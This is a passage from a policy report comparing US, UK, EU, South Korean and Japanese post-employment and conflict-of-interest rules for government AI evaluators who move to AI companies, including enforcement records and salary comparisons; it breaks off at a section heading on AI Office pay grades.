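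A year later she moves to Company B, whose models she never tested. She may speak to CAISI for Company B about those models straight away. But the ban concerning A-1 still applies, because it is tied to the matter, whoever employs her. If Company B wanted CAISI to publish a harsher account of A-1, she could not argue for this to CAISI. Section 207 would not prevent her from helping Company B's staff write the argument.

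Her former manager, who earned $205,000 in basic pay and supervised all the tests, would have less freedom if he moved directly to Company B. He could do the same research and give the same private advice, but for a year he could not ask CAISI for anything on Company B's behalf. For two years, he also could not represent the company on any test that had been pending under him in his last year in government.

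These restrictions barely limit a technical employee, since an AI company has other people to talk to the government. They also do little to protect CAISI from the most likely harm, which is that Company A learns from her how to do well on the next test. Still, there are reasons to allow private advice. A company that understands why its safeguards failed can fix them, and a ban on advice would in practice keep evaluators out of most safety jobs in the industry.

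### Rules that apply before she leaves

Maskell recounts that in 1980 another appeals court described the problem of the official with "his eye cocked toward subsequent private employment". The main criminal law on this, 18 U.S.C. § 208, forbids an employee to act officially in a particular matter in which she, or an organisation with which she is negotiating for a job, has a financial interest. OGE's *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* describes the duty more broadly, as requiring every employee to recuse herself from government matters that affect the financial interest of someone with whom she is seeking employment.

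Under Section 208, an evaluator discussing a job with Company A must stop working on tests of that company's models. It is less clear whether she must also give up tests of a rival, Company B, because a bad result for Company B could help Company A. That benefit would matter if the two were competing for a contract that depended on the result, but a general benefit from a rival's setback is probably too remote. The lifetime ban covers only matters involving specific parties, but Section 208 has no such limit, so she might also have to give up work on a testing standard for a few frontier companies. In a small centre, a job search could keep an evaluator from doing much of her work.

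The same law applies to evaluators who arrive from industry. Someone who joins CAISI while still holding shares in her former company generally cannot test its models unless she sells the shares or gets a waiver. OGE reports that executive branch agencies issued 249 such waivers to employees in 2025, plus 102 to members of advisory committees. Campaign Legal Center (2026), an advocacy group, points to a rise in the number of waivers. The rise might mean that agencies have become more lenient, or that they have hired more people with complicated finances.

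Certain senior employees must also notify their ethics office in writing when they start negotiating for an outside job. They filed 3,568 such notices in 2025. A lower-ranking evaluator must still recuse herself but may not have to file a notice. Her managers might then have no record of when the talks began, so they couldn't tell whether she ran a test after that date.

Officials who buy things for the government face stricter rules under the Procurement Integrity Act. According to Covington, anyone who takes part personally and substantially in a procurement must promptly report any contact with a bidder about a job, and generally must either turn down the job or withdraw from the procurement. People who held certain key roles in a procurement worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the winning company for a year after leaving government. Unlike Section 207, this rule bars them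 from taking a paid job with the company.

The pay ban will rarely affect CAISI's evaluators, because they test models rather than buy them and the centre's entire annual budget is $10 million. But it could apply to an evaluator who joins the panel that chooses a supplier for another agency's large AI contract. The Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, has also found that a bidder can be disqualified if it gained an unfair advantage by hiring a former official who knew useful non-public information about the procurement.

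### Temporary staff, secondees and political appointees

Federal agencies can take on experts as special government employees, who work for up to 130 days in a year. The lifetime ban applies to them as it does to permanent staff, but the one-year contact ban applies only if they served at least 60 days in a senior post during their last year, as NIH's *One-Year Cooling Off Period for Senior Employees* explains. A professor who advised CAISI for 40 days could represent an AI company before CAISI as soon as she left, except on matters she had worked on.

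The rules are stricter for staff on loan from private companies under the federal exchange programme in chapter 37 of Title 5, because the one-year contact ban applies to them whatever their pay. An engineer on such a loan to CAISI would return to her company knowing how CAISI tests the company's rivals. For a year she could not lobby CAISI for her company, but she could tell her colleagues about the tests as far as her confidentiality duties allowed.

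Some presidents have also required political appointees to sign an ethics pledge. President Clinton's pledge generally extended certain restrictions to five years, and President Obama's barred appointees from lobbying senior officials for the rest of his administration. President Trump rescinded President Biden's pledge soon after returning to office in January 2025, and Covington found that he had not replaced it at the time. No new pledge appears to be in force now. OGE had issued no advisory about one by the end of November 2026, and it had dropped the pledge questions from its annual survey of agencies. Career evaluators would be unaffected in any case, since the Biden pledge applied only to political appointees.

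### Penalties and prosecutions

Violating Section 207 or 208 is a crime, punishable under 18 U.S.C. § 216 by fines and up to one year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful. The government can also sue for a civil penalty or ask a court to stop the conduct.

The government rarely prosecutes former employees under Section 207. The Office of Government Ethics's *Conflict of Interest Prosecution Surveys Index (by Statute)* lists 11 cases under that section in the annual surveys for 2015 to 2024, or about one a year for the whole executive branch. Eight involved the lifetime ban, two the one-year contact ban and one the limit on helping foreign governments. The two-year ban last appears in the survey for 2011. The index lists 48 cases under Section 208 over the same ten years, some of which also appear under Section 207. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from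 TRAC, a research project that collects federal enforcement records, shows two prosecutions under Section 208 for fiscal year 2026, but the count for that year is incomplete.

Agencies suspect more violations than prosecutors pursue. In 2025, agencies made 141 referrals to the Justice Department about possible breaches of the criminal conflict-of-interest laws, according to OGE. They also took 18 disciplinary actions based on criminal or civil statutes, two-thirds of them under Section 208. Referrals and prosecutions in the same year may concern different cases, so the figures don't give a prosecution rate.

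Prosecutions may be rare because most people obey the rules, or because violations are hard to detect and prove. Post-government employment was among the four subjects on which employees most often sought ethics advice in 2025, and people who ask first are less likely to break the law by mistake. But a violation may be a single phone call between former colleagues, neither of whom has much reason to report it, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the caller meant to influence the government.

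The ethics offices that might notice violations are thinly staffed. About three-quarters of agencies' chief ethics officials spent less than a quarter of their time on ethics in 2025, and 56 of the 139 agencies that answered a survey by the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) wanted more resources. OGE calls compliance with financial disclosure high because officials filed about 99% of the required public reports. Campaign Legal Center emphasises that 418 reports were never filed, up from 110 the year before. Agencies did not report any of the non-filers to the Attorney General.

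## What conditions does the United Kingdom set when AI officials join companies?

Under the UK's Business Appointment Rules, an AISI evaluator who wants to join an AI company usually has to ask the government first, unlike a CAISI evaluator. Officials can make the evaluator wait up to two years or advise against taking the job at all. But the rules are not law, and nobody can fine or prosecute an evaluator for ignoring the decision.

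### Who has to apply, and who decides

The rules cover every civil servant, permanent or fixed-term, and therefore everyone AISI employs. The current text, *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (updated 13 October 2025), applies to members of the Senior Civil Service for two years after their last paid day and to more junior staff for one year. In exceptional cases, a department can extend the one-year period to two years for a particular role. The Senior Civil Service consists of deputy directors (SCS1), directors (SCS2), directors general (SCS3) and the permanent secretaries who run departments. Most evaluators are probably too junior to belong to it, but some of AISI's team leaders may.

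Directors general and permanent secretaries must apply for any job they want to take within the two years. Everyone else applies only if her circumstances match at least one of seven triggers. Three of them matter most to an evaluator:

- she had official dealings with the new employer in her last two years in the civil service;
- in those two years she had access to unannounced policy or other privileged information affecting the new employer; or
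- her work gave her access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors.

An evaluator who tested Company A's unreleased model meets the first trigger if she joins Company A. If she joins Company B, whose models she has not tested, she meets the third because she knows what Company A is about to release. Nearly anyone who has tested unreleased models at AISI would therefore have to apply before joining a frontier company.

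The official fills in a form about the job and her past dealings with the employer, and someone in her management chain countersigns it. She must not sign a contract or announce the move until she receives the final decision. For an academic post she can use a shorter form, because the government considers such jobs less risky.

The department that employed the official decides on most applications. Stuart (2025), who heads the Civil Service Commission, writes in *Advising on exits* that departments handle the vast majority themselves. Only applications from directors general and above go to the Commission, an independent body that also regulates recruitment. The Commission advises the Prime Minister, who makes the final decision. For example, it handled an application from Michael Potter, a former Government Chief Digital Officer, to join the advisory board of an AI trade body (Civil Service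 Commission, *Paid appointment with UKAI Trade Organisation Limited*, 2026).

A department knows better than any outside body what its evaluator has seen, but it may want to stay on good terms with the company hiring her.

For AISI staff, that department used to be DSIT. Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026 and gave responsibility for AISI to a new AI Taskforce that reports to him, according to research firm Verdantix's note *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Whichever department now employs AISI staff will presumably decide on their applications.

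### The tests and the conditions

Officials consider whether the applicant may have favoured the employer in the hope of a job, and whether she may exploit her contacts or sensitive information. Unlike Section 207, the rules also deal directly with what she knows. Officials ask whether the employer would gain an improper advantage from her knowledge of unannounced policy or its competitors.

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, the guidance that accompanies the rules, warns that if an applicant has seen commercially sensitive information, conditions or a delay may not be enough to remove the risk. In that case, the department should advise her against taking the job. Read literally, this could apply to an evaluator who leaves for a direct rival of a company whose model she has just tested. The Cabinet Office also expects officials not to move into a sector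 for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility, unless they can show that the move would raise no reasonable concern. An evaluator could argue that she held no regulatory responsibility because AISI does not regulate companies.

The guidance is more lenient towards people returning to a former profession, because they had experience of the sector before they joined the government. This helps the many AISI recruits who came from AI companies. The leniency makes sense for general expertise but less sense for secrets, because a researcher who came to AISI from Company B and goes back there knows as much about Company A's unreleased model as a colleague who came from a university.

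If the department approves the move, it can attach conditions for up to two years from the applicant's last paid day. These can include a waiting period of up to two years, though only permanent secretaries face a standard minimum of three months. The department can also bar the applicant from particular parts of the new employer's business, such as dealings with the applicant's old department. The duty not to use privileged information has no end date.

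A contact ban, which British officials call a lobbying ban, can also last up to two years. Directors general and above normally get the full two years. A former official breaks the ban if she approaches the government to ask for a meeting, seek a decision or promote her employer's position. She may answer the government's questions, accept its invitations and share facts openly, for example in published research. An evaluator at Company A could explain a model's safeguards if AISI asked her to, but she could not call AISI to argue that it had misjudged the model. This ban ends much sooner than the American lifetime ban, but it is wider because it covers the whole government and matters she never worked on.

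The department does not have to pay an evaluator during a waiting period. It should first try to find her other work. If there is none, it can consider compensating her after consulting the Cabinet Office and taking into account whether she could reasonably have expected to wait. When she joins AISI, she therefore can't know whether she will have to wait, or whether she would be paid if she did.

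### The science department's decisions

Departments publish their decisions only for the Senior Civil Service. DSIT says its 2025 table covers people at SCS1, SCS2 and equivalent grades, including special advisers, who are political appointees. Four of the officials in the tables for 2025 and early 2026 left AI posts to join an AI company or an organisation that works on AI.

| Official | Former post | New job | Time between jobs | Contact ban |
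|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director, AI international policy | External affairs, Anthropic | 18 days | No contact for three months, and no lobbying for a year |
| Imran Shafi | Director, AI opportunities and AI policy | Chief strategy officer, Nscale | Start date not settled | One year |
| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering | Technical staff, Anthropic | One day | None listed |
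| Liam Wilkinson | Head of AI incubation | Principal applied AI engineer, Tony Blair Institute | 13 days | One year |

McGregor's conditions were the most detailed. DSIT immediately removed her from all live policy discussions. She could start at Anthropic in March 2025, but she could not have any dealings with the UK government for three months after leaving the department. For a year, she could not lobby the government for policies that would specifically benefit Anthropic, or for funding or contracts that would give the company an unfair advantage.

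DSIT also said that, despite the one-year ban, McGregor could build relationships with the government, share Anthropic's research, and work on every part of a memorandum of understanding that the government and Anthropic had recently agreed. She could also work with the government wherever its interests and Anthropic's aligned. There was a practical case for this, since the government wanted the cooperation and McGregor understood both sides. But a company can present almost any proposal as serving the government's interests, so that last exemption left the ban covering rather little. If she had worked on the memorandum while in office, a rule like the American lifetime ban would probably have stopped her from representing Anthropic on it.

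Shafi went to Nscale, a British company that provides computing power for AI. DSIT also took him off live policy discussions and barred him from lobbying for the company for a year, except for contact on matters "aligned with government policy". Lowe left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic the next day. Before leaving, he had to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic, and afterwards he could not use privileged information. DSIT attached both conditions to nearly every move it approved.

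Wilkinson took an engineering job and still got a one-year contact ban, according to the table that DSIT (2026) published for January to March. His case does not fit the pattern suggested by the previous three, that policy officials get contact bans and technical staff do not. His new employer, the think tank founded by the former prime minister Tony Blair, advises governments and is building AI tools that it hopes to sell to them, according to Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva, in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*. DSIT may have expected Wilkinson, but not Lowe, to deal with officials in his new job. It gave no reasons, and two engineers are too few to tell. Recusal followed job type more closely, since DSIT took both policy officials off live policy work and listed no such condition for either engineer.

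The other published decisions support the idea that DSIT was mainly thinking about lobbying. DSIT's table and an earlier one covering January 2023 to September 2024 list 12 people in total, and Lowe is the only one without a contact ban. A director of communications who went to the England and Wales Cricket Board got a one-year ban, and a deputy director who became head of communications at One Small Thing got a two-year ban. A head of communications is more likely than an engineer to lobby the government, but Lowe may well have known more that was valuable to his new employer.

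None of the 12 decisions included a waiting period. At least one shows signs of haste. When Charlie Ogilvie, a deputy director for strategy, left for Universities UK, DSIT published a decision based on an evidently unfinished template, with a ban lasting "6 months/one year" on lobbying for "[Insert Company Name]". In the same decision, DSIT specifically warned him against using what he knew about negotiations over research funding, so it could tailor its conditions when it saw a particular risk.

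DSIT's standard conditions would suit evaluators poorly. An evaluator with an offer from Company A would have to avoid "commercial discussions" involving the company, but a safety test is not obviously a commercial discussion. She could therefore keep testing Company A's models until her last day without technically breaching her conditions, unless the department added a recusal like McGregor's and applied it to live tests. The ban on using privileged information suits her work much better, but the department would be unlikely to notice if she broke it.

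No job title in these tables mentions AISI, but evaluators may still have joined companies and faced conditions. The government keeps decisions about staff below SCS1 confidential, and AISI's extra pay for technical staff does not in itself move them into a senior grade. Most evaluators are probably below SCS1, so outsiders cannot check whether the government has ever made one wait before joining a company.

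Political figures have faced longer bans. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak and his chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, both got two-year lobbying bans and now work for Anthropic, Sunak as an adviser, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. Matt Clifford, who advised two prime ministers on AI, joined Anthropic about a year after leaving Downing Street, according to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*.

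### An official who came back on loan

Conditions on leaving are meant for officials who have left government, but it can be unclear whether someone has. In March 2026, openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the institute hired a senior civil servant who had led the government's AI programme, then seconded her straight back to her old job. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole in the rules against lobbying former colleagues.

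The official was Laura Gilbert, who had founded the data science team in Downing Street and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, and left in January 2025. She disputed part of the account, telling openDemocracy that the secondment came from a different body, the Ellison Institute of Technology, and that she returned briefly to hand her technical team over to DSIT and to an interim successor. The Tony Blair Institute also said that she had agreed to help transfer her team. The Ellison Institute did not respond. According to openDemocracy, she left DSIT again after four months to become head of AI at the Tony Blair Institute.

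Gilbert's published biographies support her account of who employed her, but they also show that the two institutes work closely together. According to OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert*, she worked for the Ellison Institute and spent one day a week on secondment to the Tony Blair Institute and another at DSIT as an expert adviser. The Ellison Institute of Technology's *Dr Laura Gilbert* describes her programme, which develops AI for governments, as joint work with the Tony Blair Institute. Geoghegan and colleagues report that Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, has given or pledged £257 million to Blair's institute.

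Nothing in these accounts shows that Gilbert broke a rule. She does not appear in DSIT's tables, but she was working at Downing Street when she left, so another department may have handled any application. She also had a good reason to return, because a technical team that moves between departments needs someone who knows its work.

Even so, a contact ban does not clearly cover this arrangement. It forbids a former official to approach the government on her employer's behalf, whereas a secondee talks to officials every day because the government has invited her in. She also picks up new information and renews her contacts, which undoes much of what a waiting period or contact ban would achieve. It is doubtful whether she has to apply again when the secondment ends. The rules cover civil servants on loan to other organisations, but they do not mention people whom outside organisations lend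 to the government. The American federal exchange programme closes part of this gap with its one-year contact ban.

There were other secondments besides Gilbert's. The AI company Faculty lent DSIT a member of staff for four months from October 2024. The Tony Blair Institute lent the department a policy adviser, Tom Westgarth, for 11 months from November 2024, and he says he advised on the government's plan for AI. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told openDemocracy that such arrangements give large technology companies influence over policy. A government spokesperson replied that the government made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise, that it did not champion individual companies, and that its usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees. The Tony Blair Institute pointed out that Westgarth had announced his secondment at the time.

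The spokesperson did not explain how those rules apply when a secondee returns to her employer. If an AISI evaluator joined Company A and the company lent her back to help with a difficult test, she might sit beside colleagues testing Company B's next model before returning to Company A.

### Why nobody can enforce the rules

A former official breaches the rules if she starts or announces a job before she has the final decision, or if she ignores the conditions attached to it. If she was senior enough for the Civil Service Commission to advise on her case, the Commission can publish the breach on its website and in its annual report. The department also tells her new employer about the conditions, and a company that wants the government's goodwill has a reason to respect them. The government can do very little else to enforce the rules.

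This weakness was the main complaint against the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which used to advise on jobs for former ministers and the most senior officials. The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* explains that ACOBA's advice had no basis in law and that the committee could only report that somebody had not complied. Eric Pickles, a former chair, told members of Parliament in 2025 that the committee was "dead in the water" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*).

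The government closed ACOBA in October 2025. The Prime Minister's adviser on ministerial standards took over its work on former ministers, and on 13 October the Civil Service Commission took over advice on senior officials and special advisers of equivalent rank. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the reform, had complained that decisions took weeks or months and that the delay put people off government jobs. He wanted quick decisions in simple cases and more attention to risky ones. He also asked the Commission to consider late applications from people who admitted their mistake, because refusing could leave them in new jobs with no conditions. The published rules still normally exclude late applications.

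Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, wrote to the head of the Cabinet Office on her final day that the restructuring alone was "unlikely to bring the benefits we all hope to see", Civil Service World reported. She wanted the government to simplify and strengthen the rules, and she feared that splitting the work between several bodies would lead them to treat similar people differently. She welcomed the government's announced plan to ask former ministers who seriously breached the rules to repay their severance pay, but she wanted consequences for everyone the rules covered.

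Some of her other criticisms apply closely to AISI. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, she argued that the rules should account for the civil service's need for short-term specialists. She also thought that officials should discuss possible conflicts when people join and throughout their service, since the present system concentrates on their departure. An evaluator on a short contract may have tested the models of every potential employer before applying to leave.

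The Civil Service Commission's new powers over junior staff only let it check how departments apply the rules. In 2026 it began gathering information from 20 ministerial departments, according to its *The Audit Process*, and it published its first audit on 17 September. These checks have some value, because departments rarely appear to find fault with their own leavers. The Ministry of Defence reviewed 106 applications over three financial years, approved them all and recorded no breaches, according to Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026). The approvals alone don't prove that the ministry was lax, since it attached conditions to some of them and people who expected to be refused may never have applied. The absence of breaches is harder to trust, because the ministry would also have recorded none if it hadn't looked for them.

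In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises on standards in public life, recommended that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions for people who break the Business Appointment Rules and for the companies that hire them. It also proposed a central public register of serious breaches, naming both the person and the employer (Allott 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). Sanctions on employers could work well for frontier AI, because a few companies do most of the hiring and all of them want good relations with governments. But the Commission had heard evidence that the rules would be unenforceable without criminal penalties, and it warned that a legally enforceable system could deter talented people from joining the public sector.

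The Institute for Government favours writing restrictions into civil servants' employment contracts, as an official review had recommended after an earlier lobbying scandal. Recruits would then know the terms before accepting the job. Sunak's government promised to set out the rules in new contracts, but the next government, under Keir Starmer, did not say whether new contracts included them.

The rules appear not to have changed in 2026. The Civil Service Commission consulted the public from June, and on 17 November it published a review recommending ways to modernise how officials leave government. The Commission can only recommend changes, because the government sets the rules.

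## What do the European Union's rules ask of AI Office staff, and how do other countries differ?

An evaluator who leaves the AI Office has to clear a new job with her old employer, as an AISI evaluator usually does, but EU law imposes this duty on her through Article 16 of the Staff Regulations, which govern employment in the EU institutions. For two years after she leaves, the European Commission can forbid her to take a job, and it can discipline her if she ignores its decision.

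### Permission to take a new job

For two years after leaving, former staff must tell the Commission about any professional activity they plan to take up, paid or unpaid. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29.6.2018 on outside activities and assignments* (2018) sets out the procedure. Former staff must submit a form at least 30 working days (about six weeks) before the job starts, and they may not start until the Commission agrees. If the Commission hasn't replied within 30 working days of receiving a complete form, it is taken to have agreed. On the form, they must also declare that they followed the conflict-of-interest rules while in office, including when they negotiated the new job.

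The British rules apply only when at least one of seven conditions is met, but a former Commission employee must declare even a job unrelated to her old one. The main exceptions to the Commission's requirement are posts at other EU institutions and unpaid private activities such as charity work.

The Commission can forbid a departing staff member's new job, or attach conditions to it, only if the job relates to her work in her last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests. A job at a frontier AI company will nearly always relate to an evaluator's recent work. To judge whether it could conflict with the Commission's interests, officials consider whether she would work on her old files, whether she would represent her new employer to the Commission, and whether the move would make people doubt her past impartiality. Any restriction has to be proportionate,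 because EU law treats the freedom to choose one's work as a fundamental right.

The Commission can impose conditions on a former staff member's new job for up to two years. It can bar her from any matter connected with her last three years' work, or ban professional contact with her former colleagues. It calls the contact ban a "cooling-off period", although she can start the job straight away.

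These conditions can also restrict private advice to new colleagues. A former employee who must stay out of a matter may not advise her new employer on it either, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission manages ‘revolving door’ moves* (2022). The largest gap in the American law is that a former CAISI evaluator may write Company A's arguments about a model she tested, provided somebody else delivers them. The EU condition, as written, closes that gap because a former AI Office evaluator subject to it may not write the arguments at all.

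For 12 months after senior officials leave, the Commission must also, in principle, forbid them to lobby its staff for an employer or client on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service. Senior officials are directors-general and directors. The AI Office is a single directorate, so the automatic ban probably covers its director and hardly anyone else.

### When a fixed contract ends

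Article 16 applies to temporary and contract agents as well as permanent officials. This is important at the AI Office because many newcomers there are on short contracts.

The two-year duty begins when the evaluator leaves, whether she resigns or her contract runs out. If her contract ends on 31 March and she wants to start at Company A the next day, she has to file the form by mid-February. If the company makes its offer in March, she may have to wait several weeks without a salary while the Commission decides. The Ombudsman found that a number of staff had filed late, so the Commission often reached its decision after they had left. Former contract agents can qualify for an unemployment allowance from the EU budget, but the 2018 decision does not entitle them to pay while they wait for permission or if they are refused it.

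The three-year period also affects short-term staff differently, because it covers everything an evaluator on a two-year contract did at the Commission. A permanent official who moved from AI to agricultural policy four years ago can leave without much concern about her earlier work.

The European Commission is unlikely to keep such people out of the industry altogether. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it wrote that most of its decisions concern former temporary and contract agents, who need to find new work. It argued that a job in the same general field doesn't automatically create a conflict, and that a policy that assumed otherwise would fail in court. But it says it always refuses jobs that would involve a specific file or project the person handled in office. An evaluator could therefore probably join Company A to do research, on condition that she stayed out of its dealings with the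 AI Office over models she had tested.

In an earlier decision, the European Ombudsman also wanted the Commission to consider whether a departing staff member had been a permanent official or on a fixed-term contract, and to scrutinize senior staff most closely. Focusing on senior staff makes sense when the risk is lobbying, because a director has better contacts than a junior specialist. It suits evaluators less well, because a junior specialist may know far more than her director about a rival's unreleased model.

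The Commission's special advisers and the national experts on loan to it from member states fall outside the 2018 decision and have separate rules. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (November 2026) describes a case about a special adviser, in which four civil society organisations allege a conflict of interest in the appointment of the Commission's Special Envoy for Industrial AI. Their complaint concerns a move into the Commission, which Article 16 does not cover.

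### What the Ombudsman found

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU bodies. For a 2022 decision by Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, her staff inspected 100 of the Commission's decisions from 2019 to 2021. Eighty were on requests to take jobs after leaving the Commission, and 20 were on requests to do outside work during unpaid leave. The Commission refused one request in each group. About a third of the requests from former staff were for private-sector work.

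The Commission refused ten requests from former staff across all its departments in those three years. In 2019 it refused three and approved 363, a refusal rate of less than 1%. The Commission says such ratios are misleading because many people leave for universities or other public bodies, and those likely to be refused usually drop the plan after informal advice. That is plausible, but nobody outside the Commission can count the dropped plans.

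In one case, the Commission allowed a senior manager, with conditions, to take a job directly linked to the manager's last three years of work, even though it would have been difficult to check whether the manager kept to those conditions. The job began three and a half months after the manager left.

O'Reilly found no maladministration, but she made three suggestions:

- The Commission should forbid a job, at least temporarily, if conditions cannot remove the risk or if nobody can monitor them.
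- It should use a wider range of conditions. For example, it could require the new employer to publish the restrictions on its website. As a minimum, the former employee should prove that she has told her employer about them.
- It should publish its decisions on senior staff soon after making them.

The Commission replied that its practice was already robust. It declined to impose duties on employers, with whom it has no legal relationship in these cases, and said that demanding proof could force lawyers to break client confidentiality. It offered to consider making some former staff report regularly on their compliance. Its only promise about publication was to release its annual report earlier in the year. All nine published decisions that O'Reilly's staff inspected were more than a year old when they appeared, so the public learned of some restrictions after they had expired or nearly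 expired.

In a 2024 reply about competition officials who join law firms, the European Commission said it now asked all former officials to tell their employers and clients about the restrictions. Since the end of June 2024, it has also required some of them to mention in any announcement of the new job that restrictions apply, though they need not say what the restrictions are.

Enforcement still depends mainly on trust. The Commission shares restrictions with the person's old department and follows up press reports and complaints, but it says that it "does not have and cannot afford" a system for checking everyone. If it discovers a breach, the penalties range from a written warning to a temporary cut in pension. A pension cut might worry a director with 25 years' service, but it is a weak threat to a contract agent who spent two years in Brussels and now earns an AI company's salary.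 Monitoring is no better elsewhere in the EU administration. A later Ombudsman inquiry covered 15 EU agencies and found that only four checked whether former staff obeyed their restrictions, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

The 2022 inquiry tells us more about how the Commission treats senior officials than about how it would treat an AI evaluator. Of the 80 files on former staff, only three concerned temporary agents and two concerned contract agents, although the Commission says these two groups make most of the requests.

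### Why the power to fine matters

If AISI or CAISI finds a serious weakness in a company's model, the company may suffer embarrassment and some delay while it fixes the problem. The same finding by the AI Office could become evidence in a case against the company. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. A slightly lenient judgement is therefore worth more to a company when it comes from the AI Office.

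A former employee's knowledge would also be more useful to the company. Someone who had read companies' answers to the AI Office's formal requests for information would know how much detail the Office considered sufficient and which gaps it tended to notice. She might also know how strong the Office's evidence against her new employer was.

The Commission's competition department has dealt with this problem for much longer and offers the closest parallel. Its former officials may never work, directly or indirectly, on a case they were responsible for in office or on one directly related to it, including in appeals to the EU courts. To help them comply, the department gives each departing official a list of their cases. The European Ombudsman's *Inspection report on how the European Commission responded to concerns* describes this list as a reminder that doesn't exclude unlisted related cases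 from the ban.

One manager's case shows how the rules apply over time. In July 2021 the manager declared a possible conflict of interest involving a law firm, and the department took the manager off cases that concerned the firm or its clients. That October the Commission approved the manager's move to the firm, with restrictions, and the manager left in January 2022. In mid-2024 the manager joined a multinational company to handle competition and regulation. The two-year period had ended by then, so the new job needed no permission, but the permanent ban still applied. When the former manager asked in November 2024 about a case that wasn't on the list, the Commission replied that it was off limits too.

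A civil society organisation had complained about the second move, but the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission responded to concerns* (2025) found no maladministration and praised the Commission's handling of the request. The decision does not name the company, but its facts match the inquiry into Nicholas Banasevic's move to Microsoft, which Armangau reported in *From Brussels to Microsoft* (2025). The episode is fairly encouraging, although it depended on a former official asking before acting.

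It is less clear how a permanent case ban would work at the AI Office. A formal investigation of Company A's model would surely count as a case, and the ban would suit it well. But the Office's informal technical talks may never lead to a formal case. The Commission's 2024 reply suggests that the general duty of integrity covers some of this informal work. According to the reply, former staff may not advise on any particular matter in which they took a personal and substantial part, if the advice would draw on non-public information. As in the United States, nobody has settled whether the next version of a model is a related matter. An AI Office evaluator can at least ask the Commission, and the answer covers private advice as well as contact with officials.

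No case of an AI Office employee leaving for an AI company appears to have been widely reported. This is weak evidence that no one has made such a move, since the Office opened only in 2024 and most of its staff are too junior for the Commission's annual report. The report covers former senior officials whose new jobs involve lobbying on their old work. If a contract agent joined a frontier developer, with or without conditions, the public would not learn of it from the Commission.

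### South Korea and Japan

Under South Korea's Public Service Ethics Act as it stood in 2025, officials from the middle grades upwards, and some junior ones in sensitive posts, could not join certain companies for three years after leaving unless an ethics committee approved the move. The ban applied if the company's business was closely related to the work of the official's old office during their last five years of service. The period is a year longer than the EU's, and a lack of response from the committee does not count as approval. The restriction probably doesn't apply to an ordinary evaluator at South Korea's AI safety institute, because the institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a publicly funded research body whose researchers are not civil servants.

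Japan's AI safety institute likewise sits within a public agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Its staff are not civil servants, although Japanese law commonly treats employees of such agencies as officials in bribery cases. Companies have also lent staff to the institute. Banning these people from joining their company afterward would make no sense, because they already work there and are expected to return. The institute has to manage the conflict of interest during the loan, by keeping them off tests of their employer's models and, if it can spare them, off tests of rivals' models.

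## How large is the pay gap, and what can governments offer?

AISI adds a large allowance to civil service salaries to compete for technical staff. CAISI has to keep pay under a ceiling that applies to most federal workers, and the AI Office pays its contract staff by grade. AI companies can pay more than all three, and often pay partly in shares.

### AISI's salaries and the technical allowance

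An AISI researcher receives a civil service base salary plus a supplement called the technical allowance. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice that was online in August 2026. It gives five levels:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
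| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance takes these jobs outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data staff. AISI justifies this by the depth of expertise the jobs require. In *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI tells applicants that the allowance is paid like the rest of their salary and that they can spend it as they wish.

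The allowance does not count towards a pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, or £21,613 a year at Level 7. The same percentage of the full £145,000 in pay would be about £42,000. Promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 does not increase the pension contribution, because only the allowance grows.

The top package was also £145,000 in 2025, but AISI's *Research Scientist* advert split it into a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. AISI has since moved £5,835 from the allowance to the base salary. It made similar changes at every other level, so the advertised totals have not changed and inflation has reduced their value. Staff did gain extra pension contributions, worth about £1,690 a year at Level 7 at the current rate.

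### CAISI's ceiling

In December 2025, CAISI advertised a research scientist job at $120,579 to $195,200, in Bands IV and V of NIST's scientific pay scale. Under the 2026 scale, which starts about 1% higher, non-supervisory staff in Washington earn $121,785 to $187,093 in Band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 in Band V (NIST, 2026).

The $197,200 at the top is the Level IV cap on most federal salaries. It limits pay most in San Francisco, where CAISI's evaluators are closest to OpenAI and Anthropic, because locality pay there adds 46.34% to basic pay, compared with 33.94% in Washington. NIST (2026) lists San Francisco salaries of $133,060 to $197,200 in Band IV and $184,950 to $197,200 in Band V. An evaluator at the top of Band IV there would get no raise from a promotion to Band V.

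### The AI Office's grades

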